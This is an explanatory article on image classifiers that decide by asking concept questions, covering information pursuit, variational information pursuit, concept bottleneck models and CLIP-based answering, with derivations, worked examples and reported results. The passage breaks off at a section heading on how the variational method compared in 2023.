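# Image classifiers that decide by asking concept questions, with questions and answers from foundation models

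## Background: classifying an image from named concepts

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a label, such as the species of a bird. Most current classifiers are neural networks that compute the label directly from the pixels, in too many arithmetic steps for a person to follow. A smaller family of classifiers asks yes/no questions about whether particular *concepts* are present in the image, then picks a label using only the answers. A concept is any visual property, part or category that has a name ("striped", "has a tail", "mammal").

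Chattopadhyay, Slocum and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretable by Design*, follow a photograph of a Great Crested Flycatcher through such a classifier. At the start, 200 bird species were in the running. Five answers established that the bird has a perching shape, an all-purpose beak and a yellow belly, and that neither its throat nor its upperparts are yellow. That left four likely species. The sixth answer counted against the Green Jay and Scott's Oriole, which have black breasts. The seventh counted against the Tropical Kingbird, whose back is greyish where the flycatcher's is buff. After nine questions the classifier gave the right species a probability of 99% and stopped. (This was a short run. The average for that classifier was 14.7 questions.)

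The nine questions and their answers form the *question-answer chain*, which serves as the explanation of the label. Partway through a run, the questions and answers so far are the *history*, and the probabilities the classifier gives the classes based on that history are its *posterior*. *Explanation length* is the number of questions in a chain.

### Explaining after the fact, and by design

Most work on explaining image classifiers adds an explanation to a trained classifier without retraining it, so its accuracy stays the same. The explanation is usually an *importance map* (also "saliency map" or "attribution map"), a picture the size of the input in which the bright pixels are supposed to be the ones that mattered for the label. In the simplest version, a pixel's brightness is a gradient, which measures how much the class score would change if that pixel changed slightly.

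The researchers who built question-asking classifiers had two complaints about importance maps. One is that these maps score raw pixels, which marks regions of the image without naming the evidence in them. *Variational Information Pursuit for Interpretable Predictions* (Chattopadhyay, Chan and colleagues, 2023) compares classification to a medical diagnosis, where one would want to know the symptoms and test results behind it as well as the disease.

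Their other complaint is that the map may have little to do with the classifier. Much of the evidence comes from two tests that Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) ran in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output downwards, and redrew the map at each stage. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the network should change. In the second, they trained a network until it had memorised shuffled labels, then compared its maps with those of a properly trained network. Two methods, Guided Backprop and Guided GradCAM, produced nearly the same map however much the researchers randomised the weights. Their maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without any training. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed both tests. Other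 methods gave mixed results. With Integrated Gradients, for example, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several rounds of randomisation, although the pattern of positive and negative values broke down almost at once.

The finding is narrower than the claims people have used it to support. In the slides for a later conference paper, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal write that after-the-fact methods "don't provide faithful explanations", citing only this study, in which some of the methods passed. Later checks also somewhat support the maps. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that every method it tried that leaves the gradients unmodified responds to random weights, and *One Wave To Explain Them All* (2024) reports the same for a newer method. But a map can change with the weights and still mislead about which pixels decided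 the label.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tried a more direct comparison in the 2022 paper, on handwritten digits and two similar sets of small black-and-white images. Each "question" uncovered a patch of 3 by 3 pixels, and the classifier kept asking until it was confident. For the same image, they took the same number of patches from an importance map, brightest first, and measured how well each selection predicted the label. On the digits, the classifier's own patches gave 96.8% accuracy, against 88.0% for DeepSHAP, the best of the map methods. On pictures of clothing, DeepSHAP did better, with 88.4% against 85.6%. I would not rely much on this comparison, because it scores patches by how well they predict the class. The questioning classifier selects patches for that purpose, whereas an importance map is meant to describe a different network.

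Researchers call a classifier *interpretable by design* if its explanation is part of how it reaches the label, rather than something produced afterwards. According to the 2022 paper, an explanation should consist of units that the user understands, use as few of them as possible, and be *sufficient*, meaning that nothing outside the explanation affected the prediction. A question-answer chain is sufficient by construction because the prediction depends only on the chain, whereas an importance map is not guaranteed to be sufficient. This design constrains the classifier, which may reduce its accuracy.

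### Concept bottleneck models

The best-known model built from named concepts is the *concept bottleneck model* (CBM). Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) revived an older idea and gave it this name in *Concept Bottleneck Models*. The first of the model's two stages, $g$, turns an image $x$ into one score per concept. The second, $f$, turns those scores into a label, so the prediction is $f(g(x))$. To turn an ordinary network into a CBM, Koh and colleagues resize a layer to have one unit per concept, and during training they penalise each unit when its output differs from the human label for its concept.

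They tested this on bird photographs with 112 attributes, such as wing colour and beak shape, and on knee x-rays with 10 clinical findings, such as bone spurs. On the x-rays, the CBMs did as well as an ordinary network. On the birds, the ordinary network mislabelled 17.5% of test images, the best CBM 19.9%, and a CBM whose two stages were trained separately about 24%. The best CBM learned both stages jointly, which lets the concept scores drift towards whatever helps predict the label and can lead to what later authors call leakage.

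The bottleneck lets a person correct the model. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact in the x-ray can overwrite that score and get a new prediction. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the recorded human labels. Correcting two of the ten findings cut the typical error in the predicted arthritis grade from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a scale from 0 to 3.

Koh and colleagues say the drawback of their method is that somebody has to mark which concepts are present in the training images. In its original form, the bird dataset has 11,788 images and 312 attributes, which comes to almost 3.7 million separate judgements.

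Question-asking classifiers share the idea of deciding from concepts but combine them differently. In the bird CBM the second stage is a weighted sum. Each species $y$ gets a score

$$s_y = b_y + \sum_j w_{yj}\, c_j,$$

where $c_j$ is the score of concept $j$, $w_{yj}$ is the weight of that concept for that species, and $b_y$ is a constant; the species with the highest total wins. All 112 concepts enter every prediction, with the same weights for every image, and the explanation is a list of 112 products. In a question chain the next question depends on the answers so far, so a flycatcher and a gull soon lead to different questions, and most of the list never comes up. The user can also watch the posterior move after each answer.

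Another limitation of a sum is that a yellow belly adds the same amount to a species' total whatever the bird's back looks like. In a chain of questions, its significance can depend on the answer about the back. Chattopadhyay and colleagues criticized CBMs for this in 2022, arguing that a linear second stage is often unrealistic and a non-linear one is a black box again. The black-box objection also applies to their own question-asking classifier. In the 2023 and 2024 versions, a neural network computes the posterior from the history, and nobody can tell from its weights why a buff back should count for so much. It is a black box to a lesser degree, because the network's input is a short list of answers and the user sees the effect of each one.

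### Language models, CLIP and visual question answering

Both designs were limited to datasets for which people had already written the questions and labeled the answers. In *Bootstrapping Variational Information Pursuit with Large Language and Vision Models*, Chattopadhyay, Chan and Vidal (2024) used foundation models for this work instead. Foundation models are large networks trained once on broad data and then reused for many tasks.

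A *large language model* is trained on a very large body of text to continue a passage, and it can reply in words to a written request. The 2024 paper uses GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, which can list features that help to recognise a ship or a tiger without being given an image, because people have written about ships and tigers at length.

*CLIP* connects text to images. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it at OpenAI on 400 million images from the internet with the text that accompanied them. It consists of two networks, one for images and one for text, and each turns its input into an *embedding*, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow in a space of many dimensions. Both networks write to the same space, so an image and a sentence become comparable. The measure of comparison is *cosine similarity*,

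$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

which is 1 when the two arrows point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training proceeds in batches. With $N$ images and their $N$ captions there are $N^2$ possible pairings, of which $N$ are right; each training step pushes the similarity of the right pairings up and that of the other $N^2 - N$ down. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768.

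To classify an image with CLIP, one embeds the class names and picks the one closest to the image. On the standard ImageNet test, this matched the accuracy of the original ResNet-50, a well-known image network, without using any of the 1.28 million labelled training images. The same procedure works with a phrase such as "a long neck" instead of a class name. The similarity between the image and the phrase is called a *CLIP score* for that concept, and it requires no human labelling. Because CLIP was trained only to compare pairings with one another, the score can rank phrases for an image but has no natural threshold between "present" and "absent".

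A *visual question-answering model* takes an image and a question in ordinary language and replies in words, such as "yes" or "no". Chattopadhyay and colleagues used one such model, BLIP-2, as a comparison in the 2024 paper. The BLIP-2 version that performed best has about 4.1 billion parameters (adjustable numbers), while their own answering network has roughly 150 million, including the parts of CLIP it uses. The difference in size matters because a single image may require dozens of answers.

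### The datasets

Five collections of labelled images recur in this research.

| Dataset | Subject | Classes | Examples of classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | everyday objects and animals | 10 | airplane, truck |
| CIFAR-100 | the same, more finely divided | 100 | apple, bed, skyscraper |
| CUB-200 | birds | 200 | Pine Grosbeak, Hooded Oriole |
| ImageNet | objects and animals of many kinds | 1,000 | armadillo, artichoke, studio couch |
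| Places365 | scenes | 365 | aquarium, baseball field |

Unlike the other datasets, CUB-200 (in full, Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011) has images that people have labelled with concepts as well as species. A single worker on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, annotated each image, and the results are noisy. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species and kept 112 of the 312 attributes. If more than half of the crow pictures are marked "black wings", every crow picture gets that label, even one that shows only the bird's head. Later work often follows the same procedure. In *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found that the voted labels agree with the original ones on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. Restricting the comparison to labels of which the annotators were certain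 raised this only to about 84%, so careless annotation does not explain all of the disagreement.

The other four datasets have no existing human answers, and neither do new questions about birds written by a language model. Checking a model's answers in these cases requires labeling a sample by hand.

### The parts of a question-asking classifier

Chattopadhyay and colleagues liken the whole procedure to the game of Twenty Questions. It needs four working parts.

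The *question set* $Q$ is the fixed list of questions that the classifier may use. The *answering model*, the only part that processes the image, answers each selected question about it. The *selection rule* picks the next question based on the history of questions and answers so far. In *information pursuit*, the rule behind most of this work, the next question is the one with the largest information gain, which is the expected reduction in uncertainty about the class. The first question is the same for every image because there is no history yet. In *stopping and prediction*, the classifier stops once one class is probable enough or further questions are expected to add little information, then returns the class with the highest posterior probability.

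### Two senses of "faithful"

Researchers use "faithful" for two different properties. *Explanation faithfulness* means the classifier based its prediction only on the stated explanation. *Answer faithfulness* means the answers agree with what people see in the image. Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the word both ways in the 2024 paper, to describe the chain as a record of how the classifier reached the label and to describe how well their answering model's answers match the truth.

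A chain of questions and answers can accurately record how the classifier reached its decision and still describe the image incorrectly. In one of the paper's examples, the image, from ImageNet, shows a shark. The chain opens with "mammal" (no), "animal" (yes) and "scaly skin" (yes). The fourth question is whether the animal lives near water, and the answering model wrongly returns "no". Because of that answer, the next questions test whether the animal is a snake, which is sensible for a scaly animal that lives away from water. After a run of negative answers, a question about marine animals gets a "yes", and by the thirteenth question the posterior is entirely on three kinds of shark.

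The guarantee of interpretability by design therefore covers only the step from the answers to the label. A neural network as opaque as any other performs the step from the image to the answers. A wrong answer about sharks and water is easy to spot. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe a harder case, in which the answering model returns "yes" to "stripes" for an image with a checkerboard pattern and no stripes. If the model does this regularly, its "yes" means something like "high-contrast pattern", but a user who reads "stripes: yes" in a chain without checking the image will take it to mean stripes.

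## Choosing the next question by information gain

The bird classifier had 312 questions available and needed nine of them to classify the flycatcher. It chose each one by *information pursuit* (IP), which requires an exact measure of the classifier's uncertainty about the species. This measure comes from information theory.

### Entropy and information gain

Let $Y$ be the class and $p(y)$ the probability of class $y$. The *entropy* of $Y$ is

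$$H(Y) = -\sum_y p(y)\,\log_2 p(y),$$

in units called bits. It is 0 when one class has all the probability, and it is largest when all $n$ classes are equally likely, where it equals $\log_2 n$. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, which is also the most that a yes/no answer can remove on average. Two hundred equally likely bird species have an entropy of 7.64 bits, so no way of asking yes/no questions can identify the species for certain in fewer than 7.64 questions on average.

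Now suppose the classifier has a history $S$ and is considering a question $q$, whose answer for an image $X$ is $q(X)$. The entropy of the current posterior is $H(Y \mid S)$. The classifier doesn't have the answer yet, so it works out the entropy that each possible answer would leave and averages these, weighting each answer by its probability. The average is $H(Y \mid q(X), S)$, and the *information gain* is the difference:

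$$I(q(X);Y \mid S) = H(Y \mid S) - H(Y \mid q(X), S).$$

This quantity is the conditional mutual information. The first term is the same for every question, so the question with the largest gain also leaves the least entropy (Chan, Ge and colleagues, 2025, *Conformal Information Pursuit for Interactively Guiding Large Language Models*).

Mutual information is symmetric, so the same number comes out if one swaps the roles of class and answer:

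$$I(q(X);Y \mid S) = H(q(X) \mid S) - H(q(X) \mid Y, S).$$

A question has high information gain if its answer is hard to predict beforehand but easy to predict once the class is known. In a collection of bird photographs, "Is there a bird?" has no information gain because the answer is always yes. "Is the bird facing left?" also has none, because knowing the species doesn't make the answer any easier to predict.

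### The procedure

With $Q$ for the question set, information pursuit is

$$q_1 = \arg\max_{q \in Q} I(q(X);Y), \qquad q_{k+1} = \arg\max_{q \in Q} I(q(X);Y \mid S_k),$$

where $\arg\max$ picks out the question with the highest value and $S_k$ is the history after $k$ answers. Formally, the history is a set of images. For an image $x$ it contains every image that would have produced the same answers so far:

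$$S_k = \{x' : q_i(x') = q_i(x) \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, k\}.$$

The posterior is the mix of classes among the images consistent with the answers so far, and each new answer narrows this set. The classifier cannot distinguish the photograph it is classifying from any other image in the set. Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2024) turn this into a test of whether a chain of questions and answers is understandable. Given any image, a user should be able to say whether it fits the answers in the chain.

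The procedure stops when every remaining question has a gain below a small threshold $\varepsilon$, or when the questions run out. If the image nearly always determines the class, a simpler rule is to stop once one class reaches a probability of $1 - \varepsilon$. In the 2022 paper, Chattopadhyay and colleagues stopped at a class probability of 99% for handwritten digits and used a gain threshold of 0.007 for birds.

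All this rests on an assumption about the question set, which they call *sufficiency*:

$$P(y \mid x) = P(y \mid \{x' : q(x') = q(x) \text{ for all } q \in Q\}).$$

Two images with the same answers to every question on the list have the same class probabilities, so once all the answers are known, the image itself adds no information about the class. If two gulls differ only in leg colour and no question mentions legs, the classifier cannot tell them apart, whatever the order of the questions.

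### Four animals

With four equally likely classes (sparrow, crow, trout and shark), the entropy is 2 bits. The list has three questions: "feathers?" (yes for the sparrow and the crow), "black?" (yes for the crow only) and "gill slits?" (yes for the shark only).

Either answer to "feathers?" leaves two equally likely animals, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the gain is 1 bit. The answer to "black?" is yes one time in four, which identifies the animal and leaves 0 bits. Otherwise, three equally likely animals remain, which is $\log_2 3 = 1.585$ bits. The average remaining uncertainty is $\tfrac{3}{4} \times 1.585 = 1.189$ bits, so the gain is $2 - 1.189 = 0.811$ bits. The gain from "gill slits?" is the same.

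| Question | Gain at the start | Gain after "feathers: yes" | Gain after "feathers: no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| feathers? | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| black? | 0.811 | 1 | 0 |
| gill slits? | 0.811 | 0 | 1 |

Information pursuit first asks "feathers?". If the answer is yes, it asks "black?" next, which provides one full bit of information. After a no, "black?" would provide no information, so it asks "gill slits?" instead. Two questions identify the class of every animal, which is the fewest possible when the uncertainty about the class is 2 bits.

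Suppose now that the answering model gets "feathers?" wrong 10% of the time, whatever the animal, and is always right about the other two questions. Before the question is asked, yes and no are still equally likely, so the answer has an entropy of 1 bit. But even someone who knows the animal can't fully predict the answer, because the 10% chance of error leaves 0.469 bits of entropy. The gain falls to $1 - 0.469 = 0.531$ bits, so the first question is now "black?" or "gill slits?", which tie for the highest gain.

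If the first two answers are both no, the sparrow and the trout remain, and the classifier asks about feathers. Half of the images never reach this unreliable question. The classifier asks 2.25 questions on average and gives the right label 95% of the time. Asking about feathers first, then choosing the second question based on the answer, would take two questions and be right 90% of the time.

The calculation works only if the classifier's probabilities include the right error rate. It also treats an answer only as evidence about the class. If the answering model were wrong about feathers every time, the gain would return to 1 bit, because an answer that is always wrong separates birds from fish as well as one that is always right. The classifier would label a sparrow correctly, but its chain of questions and answers would include the false answer that the sparrow has no feathers.

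### Greedy choice and the shortest chain

Information pursuit is *greedy*: it takes the best next step without considering what the step makes possible later. What one would really like is the shortest chain on average. Chattopadhyay and colleagues write this ideal as an optimisation over strategies $\pi$, where a strategy is any rule that turns a history into a next question or a decision to stop:

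$$\min_\pi \; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of questions}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}\big[d\big(P(Y \mid X),\, P(Y \mid \text{chain})\big)\big] \le \varepsilon.$$

Here $d$ measures how far apart two sets of class probabilities are. The constraint requires that the answers in the chain predict the class nearly as well as the whole image would. The problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it stays feasible as the list of questions grows. In *Performance Bounds for Active Binary Testing with Information Maximization*, a later paper on greedy testing, Chattopadhyay, Haeffele and colleagues (2024) call finding the best strategy "virtually impossible" in most real applications.

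The simplest case where greedy selection fails is the *exclusive-or*. Suppose each tile in a set of pictures is red half the time and, independently, striped half the time. A tile belongs to class A if it is red or striped but not both, and to class B otherwise. The two classes are equally likely whether or not the tile is red, so asking "Red?" gains 0 bits. The same is true of "Striped?". Together, the two answers determine the class, a gain of 1 bit. A classifier that stops when no single question has a positive gain would therefore stop before asking anything.

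Chattopadhyay and colleagues deal with a version of this case in an appendix to the 2022 paper. Their classifier stops only after the best available gain has stayed below the threshold for several questions in a row, a number they tune on data. If it happens to ask "red?", the gain of "striped?" rises to 1 bit. But if the list also has 298 irrelevant questions, all 300 start with a gain of 0, so the classifier has to pick among them at random. It then takes about 100 questions on average to reach either of the two that matter.

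In general, how many more questions the greedy strategy needs than the best strategy depends on what the questions have to distinguish. *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations* (Golovin, Krause and Ray, 2010) reviews the case where each hypothesis fixes the answers to all the questions and the aim is to identify the hypothesis. In that case, the greedy strategy needs at most $\ln(1/p_{\min}) + 1$ times as many questions as the best strategy, where $p_{\min}$ is the probability of the least likely hypothesis. For 200 equally likely species, each with a single fixed pattern of answers, the factor is 6.3. This bound is loose, but finding a strategy with a substantially better one is NP-hard in general.

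However, photographs of one species don't all produce the same answers. Many patterns then belong to one class, and only the class matters. Golovin and colleagues show that in this setting, greedy selection by information gain about the class can require on the order of $n/\log n$ times as many tests as the optimum, where $n$ is the number of patterns. As with the tiles, this happens because tests can be far more informative together than separately. Trying to identify the full pattern instead of the class doesn't solve the problem. In another of their examples, one test would determine the class, but a procedure that tries to identify the pattern may use $n/2$ tests on average.

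Other results favour the greedy rule. In *Twenty questions with noise*, Jedynak, Frazier and Sznitman (2012) prove that, when searching for a target's location with noisy answers, reducing the expected entropy as much as possible at each step is also optimal over the whole sequence. For classification, Chattopadhyay and colleagues prove that information pursuit needs between $H(Y)$ and $H(Y) + 1$ questions on average, at most one more than the best strategy, provided that the list contains every yes/no question whose answer the class determines. For 200 species, the list would need a question for every possible group of species. There are about $10^{60}$ such groups, and nearly all of them have no name. Chattopadhyay and colleagues describe guarantees for ordinary lists as an open problem.

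The theory therefore doesn't establish how close a real classifier comes to the shortest chains. The exclusive-or pattern is probably rare among bird species, which tend to differ in features that are informative one at a time. The bird classifier still asks 14.7 questions on average, nearly double the 7.64 it would need for 200 species if each one yielded a full bit. Some of the excess must come from wrong answers and from features that split the species unevenly, and only a comparison with the optimal strategy could show how much comes from choosing questions greedily.

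### From road tracking to a model of all the answers

The procedure comes from *An Active Testing Model for Tracking Roads in Satellite Images* (Geman and Jedynak, 1996), though similar ideas are older. *Stepwise Entropy Reduction*, a review of the theory, cites a 1960 symposium paper on diagnosis by information theory. Geman and Jedynak called their strategy "active testing" and cited the game of Twenty Questions as a motivation. They wanted to find the position of a road, and each test was a filter that responds to a short stretch of road at one place in the image. After each result, their program computed which test would now remove the most entropy and ran that test next. Given a starting point and a direction, it followed highways in southern France for about a hundred kilometres without help, on images in which a pixel covered ten metres.

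That work was not meant to explain its decisions, and a filter response means little to most people. Branson and colleagues later applied the same principle to identifying birds, with a human user answering questions about the photograph. The 2022 paper by Chattopadhyay, Geman and colleagues turned information pursuit into a way to build classifiers whose chains of questions and answers serve as explanations. It also dropped an assumption that earlier versions needed.

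Computing a question's information gain requires the probability of each answer for each class, given the history of questions and answers. Estimating these probabilities by counting training images with the same history soon fails, because too few images match. Even if each answer only halved the 11,788 photographs in the bird dataset, fewer than two would remain after 13 answers. Decision trees choose their questions from such counts, so their deeper branches are fitted to a handful of examples.

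Earlier work dealt with the shortage by assuming that answers are independent within each class, so it needed only a separate probability for each question and class. But the assumption is usually false. Among mallards, a green head and a yellow bill occur together, because males have both and females have neither. A classifier that treats the two answers as independent counts the same evidence twice and becomes too confident.

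Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the assumption with a weaker one. They added a list of hidden numbers $z$, meant to carry whatever the answers have in common besides the class, such as sex, pose or lighting, and assumed independence only when both $y$ and $z$ are fixed:

$$p(\text{all answers}, z, y) = p(y)\,p(z)\prod_{q \in Q} p(q(x) \mid z, y).$$

They learned the probabilities with a *variational autoencoder*, a pair of neural networks trained together. One network compresses the class and the full set of answers into $z$, and the other takes $z$ and the class and returns a probability for each answer. The result is a *generative model*, which can produce plausible sets of answers for any class. For birds, they trained it on answers from the same network that would answer the questions at test time, so that the model could account for that network's mistakes. In practice, the 10%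 error in the four-animal example would enter the calculation through this training.

When a new image arrives, the classifier has to find out which values of $z$ fit the history. It does so separately for each class $y$ by a sampling method called the unadjusted Langevin algorithm, which repeats the step

$$z_{\text{new}} = z_{\text{old}} + \eta\,\nabla U(z_{\text{old}}) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\zeta.$$

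The gradient $\nabla U$ points towards values of $z$ that make the observed answers more probable, $\eta$ is the step size, and $\zeta$ is random noise that keeps the samples spread over all the plausible values instead of converging on the best one. Averaging the second network's output over these samples gives the probability of every possible answer to every remaining question, for each class. The classifier uses these probabilities in the formula above to compute each question's information gain. It asks the question with the largest gain, then updates the posterior by Bayes' rule, multiplying each class's probability by the probability of the answer under that class and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to 1.

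A run can be seen as one branch of a decision tree that is never built in full. The full tree would double in size with each level, so it could not be very deep, whereas a single branch can be as long as the image requires.

### Results and cost

Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested this version on five tasks. Three used MNIST (handwritten digits), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing), which have 10 classes each. These are the image sets from the comparison with importance maps, and the questions were again 3-by-3 patches. The fourth, the bird task, used all 312 attributes. The fifth was to assign *Huffington Post* headlines to one of 10 topics by asking whether particular words occur in them.

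| Task | Questions available | Average asked | Decision tree | Information pursuit | Same model, all answers | Best network on the raw input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 676 | 5.2 | 90.2% | 96.8% | 99.1% | 99.8% |
| KMNIST | 676 | 12.9 | 78.0% | 91.0% | 94.3% | 98.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 676 | 14.5 | 80.8% | 85.6% | 87.6% | 96.7% |
| Birds | 312 | 14.7 | 68.8% | 76.7% | 76.8% | 82.7% |
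| Headlines | 1,000 | 199.3 | 63.0% | 71.2% | 71.7% | 86.5% |

Information pursuit beat an ordinary decision tree on every task, by 5 to 13 percentage points. The last three columns separate the accuracy lost by replacing the input with answers from the accuracy lost by stopping early. For birds, replacing the photograph with 312 answers lowered accuracy by about 6 points, and asking fewer than 5% of the questions lowered it by another 0.1. An ordinary neural network given all 312 answers did no better, at 76.3%, so the generative model did not limit accuracy. The pattern is stronger for headlines, because a list of words leaves out their order. For both birds and headlines, the sufficiency assumption is plainly false, and a better selection rule would recover almost none of the lost accuracy. On the digits, most of the loss came from stopping early.

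In one example, the digit is a 6. The method first selects a patch near the centre of the image, as it does for every digit. This patch contains part of a vertical stroke, which moves the posterior towards 1. The next patch, about three pixels lower, contains a horizontal stroke and shifts the probability to 2, 3, 6 and 8. Two more patches raise the probability of 6 above 90%.

The length of an explanation depends on what counts as one question. The digit classifier needed an average of 21.1 questions when each covered a single pixel. With 4-by-4 patches it needed only 4.6, but these covered 54.7 pixels. Chains can also get long when the questions are poor, as they are for the headlines. A headline contains on average 8.6 of the 1,000 words on the list, so nearly every answer is no. If a question gets a yes 0.86% of the time, the entropy of its answer is about 0.07 bits, which is the most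 information it can gain. In the example that Chattopadhyay and colleagues print, the classifier asked 125 questions before it settled on "Travel", and they show only the 20 that moved the posterior most. A chain of that length is a complete record of the decision, but few people would read it as an explanation.

The main obstacle to wider use was computing time. At each step, the method draws thousands of samples (12,000 for the image tasks) and then computes a probability for every combination of question, answer and class. For the birds, that is 312 × 2 × 200, or about 125,000 probabilities. Chattopadhyay and colleagues reported in 2023 that choosing a single question took about 47 seconds on a GPU server, even for MNIST, one of the easiest tasks in machine learning. At 5.2 questions per digit, one image takes about four minutes, and the 10,000 images of the standard test set take about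 four weeks. They then trained a network to pick the next question directly, without a model of all the answers.

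## Selecting questions without a full model of the answers

The generative model from 2022 estimates the probability of every answer to every question, but the classifier uses these probabilities mainly to find the next question. In 2023, Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced the model with two networks. Given a history, the *querier*, $g$, returns the next question, and the *classifier network*, $f$, returns a probability for each class. They call the method *variational information pursuit* (V-IP). It is "variational" because it solves an optimisation problem instead of computing the information gain directly.

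At test time, the querier starts from an empty history and runs again after each answer. For birds, the first question is about bill shape. In one run on a photo of a Laysan Albatross, the ten most probable species are all similar-looking seabirds, and after 14 questions the classifier network assigns the correct species a probability above 99%.

### Why one loss trains both networks

Training requires a measure of how far one set of class probabilities $R$ is from another set $P$. V-IP uses the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*,

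$$D(P \,\|\, R) = \sum_y P(y)\log_2 \frac{P(y)}{R(y)},$$

which is 0 when the two sets agree and positive otherwise. The training objective is

$$\min_{f,g}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,S}\Big[D\big(P(Y \mid X)\,\big\|\, f(S \cup \{q, q(X)\})\big)\Big], \qquad q = g(S).$$

Given an image and some history of answers about it, the querier adds one question, and the classifier network's probabilities are then compared with those that the whole image would justify.

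Information gain doesn't appear in this formula, but it is there implicitly. Fix one history $s$, and write $R$ for the probabilities that the classifier network returns once it has the new answer. The expected loss then splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,R)\big] = I(X;Y \mid q(X), s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P(Y \mid q(X), s)\,\|\,R)\big].$$

The first part is how much information about the class the image still holds after the answer. The second is the distance between the classifier network's output and the true posterior.

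The answer $q(X)$ is a function of the image, so someone who has the image learns nothing more from the answer. What the image can still add after the answer is therefore what it could tell before, less the information gain:

$$I(X;Y \mid q(X), s) = I(X;Y \mid s) - I(q(X);Y \mid s).$$

Substituting this into the expected loss gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(P(Y \mid X)\,\|\,R)\big] = I(X;Y \mid s) - I(q(X);Y \mid s) + \mathbb{E}\big[D(P(Y \mid q(X), s)\,\|\,R)\big].$$

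The first term on the right depends only on the history, so neither network can change it. The last term is never negative, and it is 0 when the classifier network returns the true posterior. The middle term is the negative of the information gain. The loss is therefore lowest when the classifier network returns the true posterior and the querier picks the question that information pursuit would pick.

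In the example with four animals, the image identifies the animal, so $I(X;Y)$ is 2 bits at the start. With an exact classifier network, the loss is $2 - 1 = 1$ bit if the first question is "feathers?" and 1.189 bits if it is "black?". The 10% error rate for feathers raises the loss for "feathers?" to 1.469 bits, so a well-trained querier would switch its first question to "black?", as information pursuit does.

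The true probabilities $P(Y \mid X)$ are unknown, but training doesn't require them. The KL divergence differs from the *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log f$ at the correct label, only by a constant that doesn't depend on the networks. Training can therefore use cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, and needs only labelled images and the answers to the questions.

The equivalence with information pursuit rests on strong assumptions. The proof treats each history separately, which requires that $f$ and $g$ can be any functions. It also requires that every history information pursuit could reach has some chance of occurring in training. Kolek, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Interpretable Queries for Explainable Image Classification with Information Pursuit*, state the condition as networks of infinite capacity and a single best question at each step, and add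 that real networks can end up with a slightly different strategy. The proof doesn't quantify the difference. A real network uses the same weights for all histories, so it will do best on the kinds of history that occurred often in training.

V-IP is still greedy because its loss accounts for only the next question, so it has the same problem with the red and striped tiles.

### Histories for training

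For the bird dataset, a history is a list of 312 numbers, with 1 for yes, −1 for no and 0 for a question not yet asked. Both networks take this list as input. The querier returns a score for each question, the highest-scoring question comes next, and its answer replaces that question's 0 in the list. When the questions are patches of an image, the history is the image with the unseen parts blanked out. Chattopadhyay and colleagues also tried a network that takes a set of question–answer pairs, but on the bird dataset it needed more questions to reach the same accuracy.

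Picking the highest score causes a problem for training. Gradient methods need to know how the loss responds to a small change in the scores, and a small change usually leaves the same question on top, so the gradient is zero. The remedy is the *straight-through softmax*. The querier makes a hard choice as before, but the training program computes the gradient as if the choice had been a soft mixture of all the questions, with weights

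$$\text{softmax}_\tau(\theta)_i = \frac{e^{\theta_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{\theta_j/\tau}},$$

where $\theta_i$ is the score of question $i$. The *temperature* $\tau$ controls how soft the mixture is. It falls from 1.0 to 0.2 during training, which brings the mixture closer to a hard choice. The resulting gradients are biased, another reason why a trained querier may miss the theoretical optimum.

Ideally, training would use only the histories that information pursuit produces, but producing them requires the querier that is still being trained. Covering every possible history is infeasible, since the 312 bird questions alone have $2^{312}$ subsets, or about $10^{94}$. Chattopadhyay and colleagues train in two stages. In the first, they draw a history length uniformly between zero and the size of the question set, then fill the history with that many random questions. In the second, they draw the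 length the same way but let the current querier choose the questions.

On most datasets the second stage gave a better trade-off between accuracy and explanation length. Using the querier's own histories from the start gave slightly better results still, but it is much slower because a history of 100 answers takes 100 passes through the querier. Both variants train mostly on histories longer than the classifier usually sees in use. The finished bird classifier stops after 18.8 questions on average, but with lengths drawn evenly from 0 to 312, only about 6% of the training histories contain fewer than 20 answers.

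### When to stop

V-IP never computes the information gain, so it can't stop when the gain gets small. Chattopadhyay and colleagues stop it after a fixed number of questions or use one of two other stopping rules.

The *confident-posterior* rule is the familiar one of stopping once a single class is probable enough, for example at 99%. Where some images remain ambiguous even with every answer known, the classifier might never reach 99%. For those tasks, the *stable-posterior* rule compares the entropy of the posterior before and after each answer,

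$$H(Y \mid S_k) - H(Y \mid S_{k+1}) \le \varepsilon,$$

and stops when the drop has stayed within the threshold $\varepsilon$ for a set number of questions in a row. Averaged over the possible answers, the drop in entropy is exactly the information gain, so each observed drop is an unbiased estimate of it.

However, a single drop in entropy can be far from the average. Suppose one species has a probability of 90% and another 10%, and the next answer is nine times as likely for the second species as for the first. The posterior moves to 50% each, and the entropy rises from 0.47 bits to 1 bit. The answer was informative, but the "drop" is negative, so it satisfies the inequality. Requiring several steps in a row to satisfy the inequality makes the classifier less likely to stop at the wrong moment, but adds a few questions for every image.

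### How V-IP compared in 2023

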